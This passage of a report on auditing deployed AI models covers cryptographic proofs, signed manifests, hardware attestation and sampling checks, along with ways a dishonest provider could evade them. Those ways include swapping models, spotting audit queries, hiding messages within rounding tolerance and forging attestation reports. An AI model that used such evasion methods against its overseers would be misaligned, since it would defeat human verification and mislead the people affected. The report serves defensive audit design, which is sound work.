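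A company may also want to prove that it did not use certain data. If it sorts the hashes of its training files before building the Merkle tree, it can show that a hash is missing by revealing the two adjacent hashes it would fall between. But changing a single comma in a book produces a different hash, so this proves only that the exact file is absent. The circuit could check for similar passages instead, but this takes more computation and requires a definition of "similar".

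Data can also enter a model indirectly. The lender may have no pirated books in its own training data, yet fine-tune a model that another company trained on them, or train on text that such a model generated. A proof that covers only the last stage of training can't show what data was used in earlier stages. The lender would need a chain of proofs going back to random initial weights, which no company can currently provide for a large language model.

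## Tying the proof to the model that is served

Even if the lender has proved that its committed model ignores postcodes, an applicant's refusal may have come from another model. The lender could switch models to save money, or to pass an audit by showing the supervisor a different model from the one it uses for customers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how a company that rents out a language model can bill for the advertised model while answering a fraction of requests with an older or smaller one. Customers can't detect this from any single reply. Pogorelec points out that an outside evaluator can't confirm that customers get the model it tested.

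To rule out a substitution, the supervisor has to connect the manifest to the commitment used in the proof, and that commitment to the answers people receive.

### From the manifest to the commitment

The manifest identifies the lender's weight file by its SHA-256 hash, h. The compliance proof refers to a commitment, c, which designers usually build from operations that need few constraints. Nobody can tell from h and c alone whether they come from the same weights. The lender could therefore sign a manifest for one model and prove compliance for another, and both the signature and the proofs would pass verification.

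One solution is to prove that h and c come from the same weights. The circuit takes the weight file and the random number r as its witness and checks that the file hashes to h and that the weights and r give c. A SHA-256 circuit needs about 25,000 constraints for every 64 bytes, so this is easy for four weights. But a single Groth16 circuit on BN254 could hash only about 700 kilobytes. Hashing the 232 gigabytes of Llama 4 Maverick would take about 90 trillion constraints, over 5,000 times as many as a proof of one token needs, and the shortcuts for matrix products don't work for hashing.

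The lender could instead prove the match for a random sample of the weight file. Suppose the manifest contains a Merkle root over one-kilobyte pieces of the file. The supervisor picks 300 pieces, and the lender proves that each one matches both the manifest and the commitment. The hashing takes about 130 million constraints, which fit in one circuit. The check would expose a commitment to an unrelated model, since nearly every piece would differ. It would probably miss a change to a single weight, though, and the postcode rule may depend on that one weight.

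For a large model, having an auditor compute both values on the lender's premises is more practical. The auditor hashes the file, runs the commitment program with the lender's r and signs a statement that h and c belong to the same weights. Committing to Maverick with FlashProve takes 39 minutes, and the auditor needs to return only when the weights change. The supervisor has to trust the auditor on this point but can still check compliance with the policy by proof. A chip with a protected area could run the same two programs and sign the result. The supervisor would then trust the chip instead of the auditor.

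The two values may also describe different versions of the model. If the manifest lists a file of decimal weights and the commitment covers the rounded whole numbers, the auditor must also round the weights. The lender can avoid this by serving the whole-number version and listing that file in the manifest, together with c.

### A proof for every answer

The most direct way to connect the commitment to the answers is to prove the inference behind each answer. For a weighted sum this takes little computation, and the lender can prove the policy and the applicant's score in the same Groth16 proof. Proving inference is much harder for large language models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the proving time of existing systems at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. FlashProve is faster, but proving still takes tens of times as much GPU time as serving.

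Somebody also has to compare the proof's public input and output with the actual application and decision. If the lender enters an income of €20,000 for someone who earns €41,500, it can still produce a valid proof of the resulting refusal. The applicant needs to see the input, or at least a hash of it that they can recompute from their own application.

### Proofs for randomly chosen answers

The lender can save most of the proving work by letting chance decide which answers it must prove:

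1. With each decision, the lender gives the applicant a receipt, which is a hash of the application, the exact score, the decision and a random number. The applicant also gets the random number, so that they can recompute the hash.
2. At the end of the day, the lender publishes the number of decisions and a Merkle root over all the receipts.
3. The lender and the supervisor then generate a random number by coin tossing, and it selects 60 decisions.
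4. The lender makes a proof of inference for each of the 60. A missing proof counts as a failure, whatever the excuse.

Suppose 5% of the day's answers came from another model. Each check has a 95% chance of picking a genuine answer, so the chance that all 60 do is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The supervisor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. This holds whether the lender made ten thousand decisions that day or ten million. With FlashProve, 60 proofs of full-length requests would take about ten minutes on one chip.

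A substituted answer fails its check only if the committed model would have answered differently, but the calculation assumes that it always fails. If the receipts recorded only "approved" or "refused", and the other model agreed with the committed one on 90% of applicants, only 0.5% of the answers would be detectably false. Sixty checks would then have a 26% chance of finding one. The receipt should therefore include the exact score, on which two models rarely agree. Long replies from a language model have the same advantage.

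If the lender knew in advance which answers the supervisor would check, it could use the committed model only for those 60 and still pass. Test questions sent by the supervisor carry this risk. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and route them to the model it claims to serve. The supervisor avoids this by drawing its sample from real applications after the lender has published its root.

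Rare substitutions are hard to catch this way. Sixty checks have a 0.6% chance of catching a lender that uses another model for one applicant in 10,000. The supervisor can improve the odds by sampling separately from the applicants it suspects are affected. If the lender scores every rural applicant with the other model, the first check of a rural applicant will expose it.

The lender might also leave some decisions out of the tree. An applicant can discover this by asking for the hashes that connect their receipt to the published root, but few will bother. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a design for parties that hardly trust each other, and it doesn't rely on customers to find omissions. Devices on the network cables would record what enters and leaves the computers, and verifiers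 would use computers cut off from all networks to check a random sample of records that the operator has already committed to. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup plan, in case they mature enough to be the better choice.

### Repeating the calculation exactly

Verifiers who can use the weights in such a sealed room don't need a zero-knowledge proof, because they can repeat the calculation and compare the results. But the order in which a GPU adds numbers affects the rounding, so an honest provider's results may differ slightly from the verifier's. If the verifier tolerates small differences, a dishonest provider can exploit the tolerance, for example by hiding messages in the output.

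Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the differences are mostly predictable. Using two common programs for running language models, without changing them or slowing them down, Cankaya got results identical to the last bit whenever five things were the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format used for serving
- the way the provider splits the model across several chips
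- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests that the chip processed together at each step

Only the last item changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The number of other requests in a batch could affect the rounding, but their text never did. Some compressed models were an exception because they used a routine that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, so even identical runs gave different results.

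The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on ordinary processors. It exactly reproduced the internal values of a 4-billion-parameter model, including about 71 million values in one test. The provider therefore only has to keep a hash of one intermediate result from late in the computation for each request, and the verifier recomputes it. A matching hash is also evidence of which software and type of chip the provider used, because most changes to either alter the rounding.

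Checking 3,200 requests would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its answers. Cankaya estimates that this would keep about three server processors busy for a day if the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and requests average 6,000 tokens. The estimate rises to at least 30 processors when imitating the rounding is included. A supervisor could afford that, but the imitation program works only for NVIDIA chips and doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the type used for most of the largest systems. In other cases, the verifier would need the same type of chip as the provider.

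Other groups are looking for methods that take less computation than full proofs but give stronger evidence than statistics. Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with a check of random samples, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes. CommitLLM, which the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems developed with the company LambdaClass, lets a provider serve a model on GPUs as usual and answer audits later, but it works only for models with public weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol with weaker guarantees than a zero-knowledge proof. On one step of a model with 7 billion parameters, it was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method of the time.

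### Attested hardware and a reference manifest

With hardware attestation, a chip vouches for every answer at little extra cost. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies this to a research funder that scores proposals with a language model. The funder wants to keep the model and its scoring rules secret, so that applicants can't write for the machine, but an appeals board must be able to check that it followed its own procedure. The design works as follows:

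1. When the funder adopts its policy, it signs a reference manifest with the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software. It stores the manifest in a public log.
2. When the server starts, its chip hashes what the server has loaded. The chip signs the result together with a nonce, a random number that the verifier has chosen for this one occasion.
3. An independent verifier compares the chip's report with the reference manifest. If the funder has loaded a different model or different rules, the hashes don't match.
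4. For each proposal, software outside the protected area cleans up the text and logs two hashes, one of the original file and one of the cleaned-up text. The software inside checks that it has received the same cleaned-up text, runs the model and hashes the output. It signs all these hashes with a key that exists only for that session and that the chip's report certifies.

The appeals board can later confirm that the approved model produced the score and that nobody changed it afterwards. To confirm that the model read what the applicant submitted, the board must repeat the clean-up on the original file and compare the hashes. Bicakci stresses that none of this shows the score was fair. The paper presents a design without measurements, so the funder would still have to find out how much the protection slows its service. Measurements from 2024, cited in *The Model State Attestation Framework*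 (Fields, 2026), suggest that the slowdown would be small. On an H100, throughput fell by about 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and by almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

In April 2026, seven months before FlashProve, Bicakci ruled out zero-knowledge proofs for large language models because they required too much computation. That conclusion still holds for grant proposals, because most are far longer than the 1,024 tokens FlashProve can handle.

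### Attacks on attested hardware

Attestation is useful only if nobody can forge the chip's report, and researchers have shown several ways to forge it since late 2025. Some require physical access to the server. One of these, TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used a device attached to the memory connection to defeat the protection of current Intel and AMD processors. It also broke attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips. SecurityWeek attributes this to the chips' reliance on protected virtual machines running on those processors.

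*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a device that makes a server read outdated memory as if it were current. On Intel's system, a machine with a backdoor could then obtain a valid report describing it as approved. Intel's stronger optional memory protection doesn't prevent this. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the device costs less than $200 to build, and the attacker needs only brief access to install it but must also control the server's software.

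Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers an attack disclosed in April 2026 that let a malicious server operator forge reports on AMD processors every time. AMD has fixed the flaw, but in September *Mior* (2026) described another software attack with the same result. *SKYFALL* also targets AMD, but it extracts data from protected machines. This threatens the secrecy of the lender's weights more than the supervisor's evidence, unless the data includes a signing key.

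Intel (2025) says its protection isn't meant to withstand physical attacks, and AMD takes the same position. This may be acceptable to a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's physical security. But the lender that a supervisor doesn't trust may run its own servers, which gives it all the time and access it needs to attack them. Attestation is much better evidence if the servers are in a data centre that the lender's staff can't enter and whose operator has no stake in the result.

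A client can also check a genuine report from a legitimate server while connected to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research that demonstrated this. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented it. A lender could use one legitimate server to produce reports and another to answer applicants. Bicakci's design makes this harder because the protected software signs each answer, and the other server could not sign its answers unless someone had extracted the key.

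### Statistical checks of the answers

When a provider offers neither proofs nor attestation, an auditor can still compare its answers with what the claimed model would produce. *API-TAIL* measures how improbable each reply is under the claimed model. Legitimate changes in settings, such as more random word choice or a different system prompt (the provider's standing instructions for every conversation), shift the scores of the whole batch together. A substitute model produces individual replies that remain unusual under any setting. Other tests that tolerate the same legitimate changes could not detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

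*AgentProv* (2026) looks at which tools a model chooses when it acts as an agent. This method detected when one model was substituted for another in all 630 pairs tested. Tests based on the text alone could wrongly flag an honest provider as cheating.

The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model for comparison, so these methods suit models with public weights best. They also provide little evidence about a provider that is trying to avoid detection. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), methods that rely only on outputs or style are often not robust against realistic substitution. A model with a hidden rule for one rare type of applicant may behave exactly like the approved model in every test.

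| Method | What the supervisor must trust | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference for every answer | The proof system and its code | Very low for a weighted sum, tens of times the GPU time of serving for a large language model | Every answer |
| Proofs for random answers | The same, plus complete records and an unpredictable draw | Depends on the number of checks, not the number of answers | Substitution above a certain rate, such as 5% with 60 checks |
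| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the firmware and whoever guards the server | Up to about 7% of throughput in 2024 tests | Every answer that the attested software signs |
| Statistical checks | A genuine reference copy, and a provider that doesn't recognise the tests | Often a few hundred queries | Substitutes that behave noticeably differently |

For a large language model, the best choice at present is to combine chip attestation of every answer with proofs or exact recalculation of a random sample. A provider would then have to forge the chip's reports to use a different model for even a few answers, and it would still face the random checks.

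### Prompts, filters and other parts outside the weights

A provider can change an AI service's behaviour without changing the model's weights. The lender could add "Be cautious with applicants from rural districts" to a language model's system prompt, and every proof about the weights would still pass.

| Part | What a manifest can list | What a proof can cover | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
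| System prompt | A hash of the text or template | That the model's input began with this text | Details filled in for each customer |
| Filters | The weights and rules of each filter | That a filter gave a certain verdict on a certain text | Whether the user saw the text that the filter approved |
| Retrieval (documents the system looks up) | A Merkle root of a dated collection | That a passage came from this collection | Whether the search found the most relevant passage; live web pages |
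| Tools | Names, versions and permissions | What the model requested, and what it did with the reply | Whether an outside tool gave a correct reply |
| Adapters | A hash of each adapter file | The result of the original weights plus the adapter | Adapters that nobody listed |

Adapters, such as the extra weights from LoRA fine-tuning, are the easiest to overlook. The software adds them to the original weights when it runs the model. If the committed model has w₄ = 0 and an adapter adds 0.5, the model that scores applicants has a postcode weight of 0.5, but the commitment to the original weights and the proof stay the same. The compliance proof should therefore cover the sum of the original weights and the adapter, and the proofs of inference must refer to the same sum.

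A system prompt is easier to handle because it is part of the model's input. A provider that wants to keep the prompt secret can publish a commitment to it and prove that each input began with the committed text. If the prompt is short, a public manifest should not contain a plain hash of it, because outsiders could guess the prompt and check their guesses against the hash.

Retrieval and tools involve parties outside the proof. A proof can show that a passage belongs to a listed collection, but showing that no other passage was more relevant would require proving the whole search. If the lender's system requests an applicant's history from a credit bureau, the bureau can sign its reply, just as it could sign the loan records used for training.

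Attestation can cover several of these parts at once, since the chip can hash everything the server loads. Anthropic has suggested that the protected software might run a model only with a signature from a safety classifier. A report on that software would then also be evidence that the filter can't be skipped. However, the chip usually measures the server only at startup. If the approved program downloads new filter rules an hour later, the measurement stays the same. The program must therefore reject any later file that isn't in the manifest, or add the file's hash to the signed record of each answer.

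### Nonces and expiry dates

The proof that w₄ = 0 for commitment c stays valid unless the proof system is broken, but the claim that the lender is serving that model can go out of date. Without a safeguard, the lender could show the supervisor last year's attestation after changing the model.

A nonce prevents this, because last year's report doesn't contain the number that the supervisor has just sent.

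A zero-knowledge proof can include a nonce as a public input, but in Groth16 the nonce must also appear in at least one constraint. Otherwise, its bundle in the public keys is zero, and the verification equation gives the same result for any nonce. The lender could then attach today's nonce to an old proof. Adding one constraint that uses the nonce, such as requiring a secret value to equal the nonce's square, prevents this.

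A nonce shows only that the evidence is new. The lender could load the approved model, answer the supervisor's challenge and switch models minutes later. Signed answers close this gap if the supervisor accepts only signatures from the key named in a current report. The supervisor can also give each report an expiry time, say 24 hours after its nonce was issued. The lender then has to restart the process every day, much as the Weight Custody Manifest requires a server to renew its permission. If the supervisor has withdrawn a model from the reference manifest in the meantime, the next report will not match it.

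Expiry dates also limit the damage from newly discovered attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware version a chip must report for the April flaw to be fixed. A supervisor can add that version to its requirements, and within a day every server either proves it has the update or loses its approval.

An applicant may appeal months after the report has expired, so the evidence has to show that the report was valid on the day of the decision. In Bicakci's design, a trusted outside service dates every record. The date can also weaken the lender's case, because the appeals board knows that the operator could have forged a record from a server whose firmware still had the April flaw.

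## Who sets the policy, keeps the manifest and accepts the proof

Evidence that the approved model scored an applicant has no official effect until someone with authority accepts it. Before accepting it, that person needs to know who wrote the policy circuit, who approved the model in the reference manifest, and whether the law allows a proof to replace an inspection.

### An audit built around proofs

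Scaramuzza and colleagues have worked out how proofs could enter an ordinary audit. Their framework, ZKMLOps, takes its name from MLOps, the routine work of training, releasing and monitoring machine-learning models. In their example, a bank wants to show an auditing company that its credit-risk scores come from an approved neural network:

1. The auditor sends the bank a letter requesting the audit.
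2. The bank's software architect and the engineer responsible for the model decide what the audit is for, which stage of the model's life it concerns and which proof system to use. They record their choices and reasons in a document called the ZKP Traceability Specification.
3. The bank's developers write a configuration file that lists the programs to run and the files each one needs.
4. The framework runs four steps in a fixed order: setup, key exchange, proof and verification. It checks before and after each step that the right files exist.
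5. The auditor receives the verification key and the proof. If the proof passes, the framework returns "compliant", and the auditor can issue a certificate.

Each proof system is a separate module, so the bank can replace one without rewriting the rest. After the warning about BN254, this may be the design's most useful feature.

The framework divides a model's life into data preparation, training and testing, inference, and monitoring after release. In an earlier survey, Scaramuzza and colleagues sorted research on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning by the same stages and found twelve works on inference, four on training, four on monitoring and two on data preparation. A lender that mislabels or omits loans does so during data preparation, the stage where an auditor has the fewest methods to choose from.

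The verdict "compliant" is too strong, because a proof of inference does not show that the declared network treats applicants properly. Someone must check that before approving the network, and the proof adds nothing to that check. The bank also supplies the verification key, so the auditor has to confirm that the key belongs to the agreed circuit.

The example also shows why outsiders should review the bank's technical choices. The architect picks ezkl, a program that converts neural networks into circuits, partly because of two claims that are false for its standard configuration, that it needs no secret setup and that it resists quantum computers. That configuration uses a universal trusted setup on BN254. A bank that copied this choice in 2025 would now have to replace its proofs.

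In their framework, Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the EU AI Act's duties on transparency, robustness and human oversight, and guidance from the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision. They do not match any article with a statement that a circuit could check. Robustness has formal definitions that would allow this, but human oversight depends on what the bank's staff do when the model is wrong, which no calculation on the weights can show.

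### What the measurements cover

The team measured proofs of inference on an eight-core server with 32 gigabytes of memory. The table shows average results for the simplest and largest networks. GKR is a method based on sum-check.

| Network | Tool | Making the proof | Checking it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | Circom | 0.75 seconds | 0.56 seconds | 0.8 KB |
| | ezkl | 0.49 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 24 KB |
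| | STARK | 315 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 280 KB |
| LeNet5 | Circom | 18.8 seconds | 0.61 seconds | 0.8 KB |
| | ezkl | 65.7 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 767 KB |
| | GKR | 0.33 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 46 KB |

The Circom proofs are probably Groth16 proofs, because they are about as long as three Groth16 points written in decimal. Checking one should take about a millisecond, so most of the half-second is probably the JavaScript program's startup time. A supervisor could avoid that delay with a faster checker.

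Proving LeNet5 was 57 times as fast with GKR as with Circom, but basic GKR requires the auditor to take part while the bank makes the proof. The STARK proof took 43 minutes for a small image network, and the team reports no STARK results for anything larger.

These times would suit a lender with a small network. If the supervisor sampled 60 decisions a day, proving them for a network like LeNet5 would take about 19 minutes with Circom or 66 minutes with ezkl. But LeNet5 is a 1990s network that reads handwritten digits and has about 60,000 weights.

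The evaluation leaves out training, data preparation and a proof of fairness. The bank is an illustration, so no real auditor has used the framework to reach a finding. The team also did not measure how long people take to agree on a policy, review a circuit or organise a setup, and this work could easily take longer than the proving. The team plans case studies in industry and proofs of fairness and robustness.

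### Who writes the policy circuit

In ZKMLOps, the audited company's staff choose what to prove. They know the model best, but they have a reason to pick a statement that the model already satisfies. A supervisor has no such reason, but may lack engineers who can write circuits. It would also need a separate circuit for each model design among the lenders it oversees. A committee of lenders, supervisors and consumer groups could write one circuit for a whole sector if the lenders accepted a common design, though reaching agreement might take years.

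Some choices that look technical are policy decisions, such as how small a postcode weight must be to count as zero, or whether to compare all rural and urban applicants or only those with similar finances. The supervisor should settle these questions in writing before an engineer starts on the circuit, because otherwise the engineer will settle them, perhaps without noticing.

The review needs a lawyer to compare the written choices with the policy and an engineer to look for missing constraints. Both could use a collection of test models that break the policy, all of which the circuit should reject. If it accepts a model that uses broadband speed in place of postcodes, the drafters can decide whether to close that loophole before a lender exploits it.

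If the proof system needs a trusted setup, the supervisor and at least one group representing applicants should also contribute to it. Publishing the circuit lets others look for mistakes.

### Who holds the reference manifest

In the design for grant evaluation, the funder signs the manifest that an appeals board later uses to judge the funder. Bicakci acknowledges that this is a conflict of interest if the funder also maintains the manifest. A lender in that position could add a model that uses postcodes to its manifest and then serve that model, and the chip's report would match the manifest.

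A public log shows when the lender added the model, so the lender can't claim to have approved it a year earlier. But the log records whatever the lender signs, so an entry isn't evidence that the model deserved approval.

Bicakci prefers an independent custodian, such as a regulator, an international standards body or a consortium of interested parties. He identifies the need for institutional coordination as the obstacle but doesn't estimate the cost. Storage would cost little, because the custodian keeps hashes rather than weights. Most of the work would be approving changes. If 200 lenders each retrained their models once a month, the custodian would add 2,400 entries a year.

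Compliance proofs could automate much of this work. When a lender retrains a model without changing its design, the custodian's software can check the new proof and add the entry. A person needs to step in only when there is a change to the circuit, to the program that prepares the inputs or to another unproved part. Bicakci also suggests independent custody for large grants and a simpler procedure for small ones. A supervisor could likewise set stricter requirements for mortgages than for small purchases on credit.

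Independent custody also creates risks. A lender that discovers a serious error can't wait two weeks for permission to fix it, so it needs a fallback that the custodian has already approved, such as sending every application to a member of staff. Anyone who stole the custodian's key could approve models for all 200 lenders. Requiring signatures from both the lender and the custodian would prevent either from adding a model alone.

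Removing a model should be easier than adding one, because a faulty model may go on harming applicants while the parties negotiate. Bicakci doesn't discuss who may revoke an entry, but a reasonable rule would let either the lender or the supervisor do so alone. Since revocation can stop a lender's business, the supervisor should have to give reasons and the lender should be able to appeal. An outside auditor who finds a problem could be allowed to suspend a model for a few days until the supervisor decides.

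The manifest should keep revoked entries and show the date and reason for each revocation, so that an appeals board can judge a decision by the rules in force when the lender made it. The reason matters because a proof can lose its value while the model remains acceptable. After the warning about BN254, for example, a supervisor would have good grounds to revoke verification keys on that curve and ask for new proofs, even though the warning is not evidence that any lender changed its model.

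### What European law requires in December 2026

The AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but the duties for high-risk uses don't apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them six days before they were due to start. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses.

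Rules that already applied remain in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment. They include bans on certain practices since February 2025 and duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026 (AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the date). None of these rules requires a lender to show that its model ignores postcodes. For now, the lender's main obligations come from discrimination and data protection law, as they did in the Finnish case.

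Even after December 2027, the lender may not need an outside auditor. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity. Authorities can demand documents and training data, and source code if testing and documents prove insufficient, but they must keep what they see confidential. A lender could add a proof to its documentation, but could not use it to refuse an inspection.

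Some of the changes could still help proofs. A circuit that compares approval rates between ethnic groups needs each applicant's group as an input, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, lets more companies process sensitive data to detect bias, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary. It also extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems built by others, which would cover a bank with a purchased scoring model.

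The late arrival of technical standards is one of the regulation's stated reasons for the delay, and work on them continues. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The simplest way for such proofs to gain legal weight would therefore be a standard that precisely defined a fairness measure and allowed a proof of the result.

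### The auditors due by 31 December

Outside audits of the largest AI companies in the United States are about to begin under a voluntary agreement. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, they agreed with the administration's AI task force to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January.

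*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that calls the accord nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that missing a deadline carries no penalty. The companies also hire their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the one over the manifest. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract may hesitate to demand evidence that the company finds awkward.

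These auditors could ask for a signed manifest now. Without one, an auditor who tests a model in January has no simple way to show that the company released the same model in February. Hashing and signing the files takes little work, and the auditor could keep a copy of the manifest so that the company can't replace it later. Compliance proofs would be harder to introduce because companies and auditors would first have to agree on exact policies.

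### Whether anyone accepts a proof

No AI law, technical standard or regulator appears to accept a zero-knowledge proof as evidence that a model complies, although a bank and its supervisor could have privately agreed to use one. The closest precedent is the EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets, which encourages member states to build in zero-knowledge proofs so that people can show, for instance, that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. That statement is simple, and a public authority has vouched for the data behind it. A proof about the lender's model has neither advantage unless someone has agreed on P and approved the commitment.

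Hardware attestation has only slightly more legal support. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for AI agents, cites a study in which 77% of organisations named the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law for the financial sector, as a reason to adopt such hardware. The survey also claims that Articles 9 and 17 of the AI Act explicitly require protection for data in use. This overstates the articles, which deal with risk management and quality management.

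The survey is more convincing in its claim that neither researchers nor regulators have specified a standard set of evidence for attested systems. This evidence might have to show which model, software and hardware processed the data, which steps ran outside the protected area, and whether an outdated report could invalidate the rest. Without a standard, each supervisor has to decide what to ask for, and a lender can't know in advance whether its evidence will be enough.

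No one appears to have deployed a scheme that joins a signed manifest to a Groth16 compliance proof. Companies already sign models, and Groth16 has been in commercial use for years, but a combined scheme also has to show that the manifest's hash and the proof's commitment refer to the same weights. Balan and colleagues, quoted by Scaramuzza and colleagues, acknowledged in 2025 that their plan for verifying every stage of an AI system had no implementation.

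### What AI vendors offer

In September 2026 Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published *Beyond Training*, a more systematic check of what is available. It rates 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had documented as of 22 May. Fifteen use technology that at least one vendor already sells. None of the four companies offered proofs of inference, which Ansari rates as needing roughly five to ten more years of research and development.

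Hardware attestation is rated higher, as "near-term", meaning two to three years. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but neither let customers verify that a reply from its language-model service came from one. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure because it largely repackages OpenAI's models. That omission may matter, since Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in protected hardware under a publicly verifiable policy.

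Three of the vendors provided tools for reporting test results, but none signed the reports cryptographically. A supervisor who received one could not use a signature to confirm who had issued it, let alone check the score.

The ratings are one person's judgement, though a second rater reviewed seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari also considered who might try to defeat each method, and found none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

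FlashProve appeared on 2 November, less than two months after the taxonomy. It is only a research prototype, so it doesn't contradict the finding about vendors, but it does weaken the forecast of five to ten years. Ansari's main objection was that proofs for the largest models took orders of magnitude too much computation for commercial use. That objection still holds if a provider proves every answer, but it is much weaker if a supervisor asks for proofs of 60 answers a day.

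### Proofs, attested hardware or confidential access

Scaramuzza and colleagues argue that ZKMLOps "resolves the fundamental conflict" between transparency and confidentiality in audits. Critics can accept the mathematics and still prefer other kinds of evidence, because proofs take too much computation or because they establish only the properties someone chose to check.

| | Compliance proof | Attested hardware | Confidential access |
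|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does the committed model satisfy P? | Did the approved model and software produce this output? | Whatever the auditor decides to ask |
| What the public can check | The proof and the circuit | The chip's report and the manifest | Only the auditor's published findings |
| Main weaknesses | A badly chosen P, faulty code, a broken curve | Forged reports, physical attacks | Restricted access, redacted findings, leaks |
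| Use with large language models | Research prototypes | Possible now, but few services offer it | In use now |

Bicakci favors attested hardware for language models because proofs for them take too much computation. Attested hardware also suits tests that must stay secret, since a provider can't make a compliance proof without seeing the questions. Bicakci cites an earlier design by Schnabl and colleagues, called attestable audits, which runs a safety test inside protected hardware and lets outsiders confirm which model took which test. In principle, the provider could load its weights and the auditor its questions without either seeing the other's, as long as the provider can't attack the chip.

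Confidential access has a different advantage because it lets an auditor look for harms nobody has specified. Suppose an auditor reads the lender's decisions and notices that people who apply after midnight get lower scores. The auditor might then find that this pattern hurts nurses and others who work at night. No rule mentions the time of day, so no circuit checks it, and attested hardware would only confirm that the approved model produced the scores.

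Access is often narrower than this, as it was for the researchers who investigated the OpenAI agents. The public also has to trust the auditor's skill and independence. A proof requires no such trust on the points it covers, and anyone can check it again years later if the proof system hasn't been broken.

The supporters are therefore right about policies that people can state exactly and check on a model of manageable size. One example is the rule that w₄ = 0, which the lender can prove without revealing its other weights. But an auditor needs to explore the model to check a rule against helping people build weapons, or to look for harms that nobody has thought of yet.

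A supervisor can use audits and proofs in turn. Once the auditor has found the midnight pattern, the supervisor can ban the time of day as an input and add the ban to the circuit. The lender then proves, without another audit, that each new version obeys the ban. Because these proofs take seconds to compute, while audits take days of skilled work, the supervisor could require proofs from all 200 lenders and audit a few chosen at random each year.
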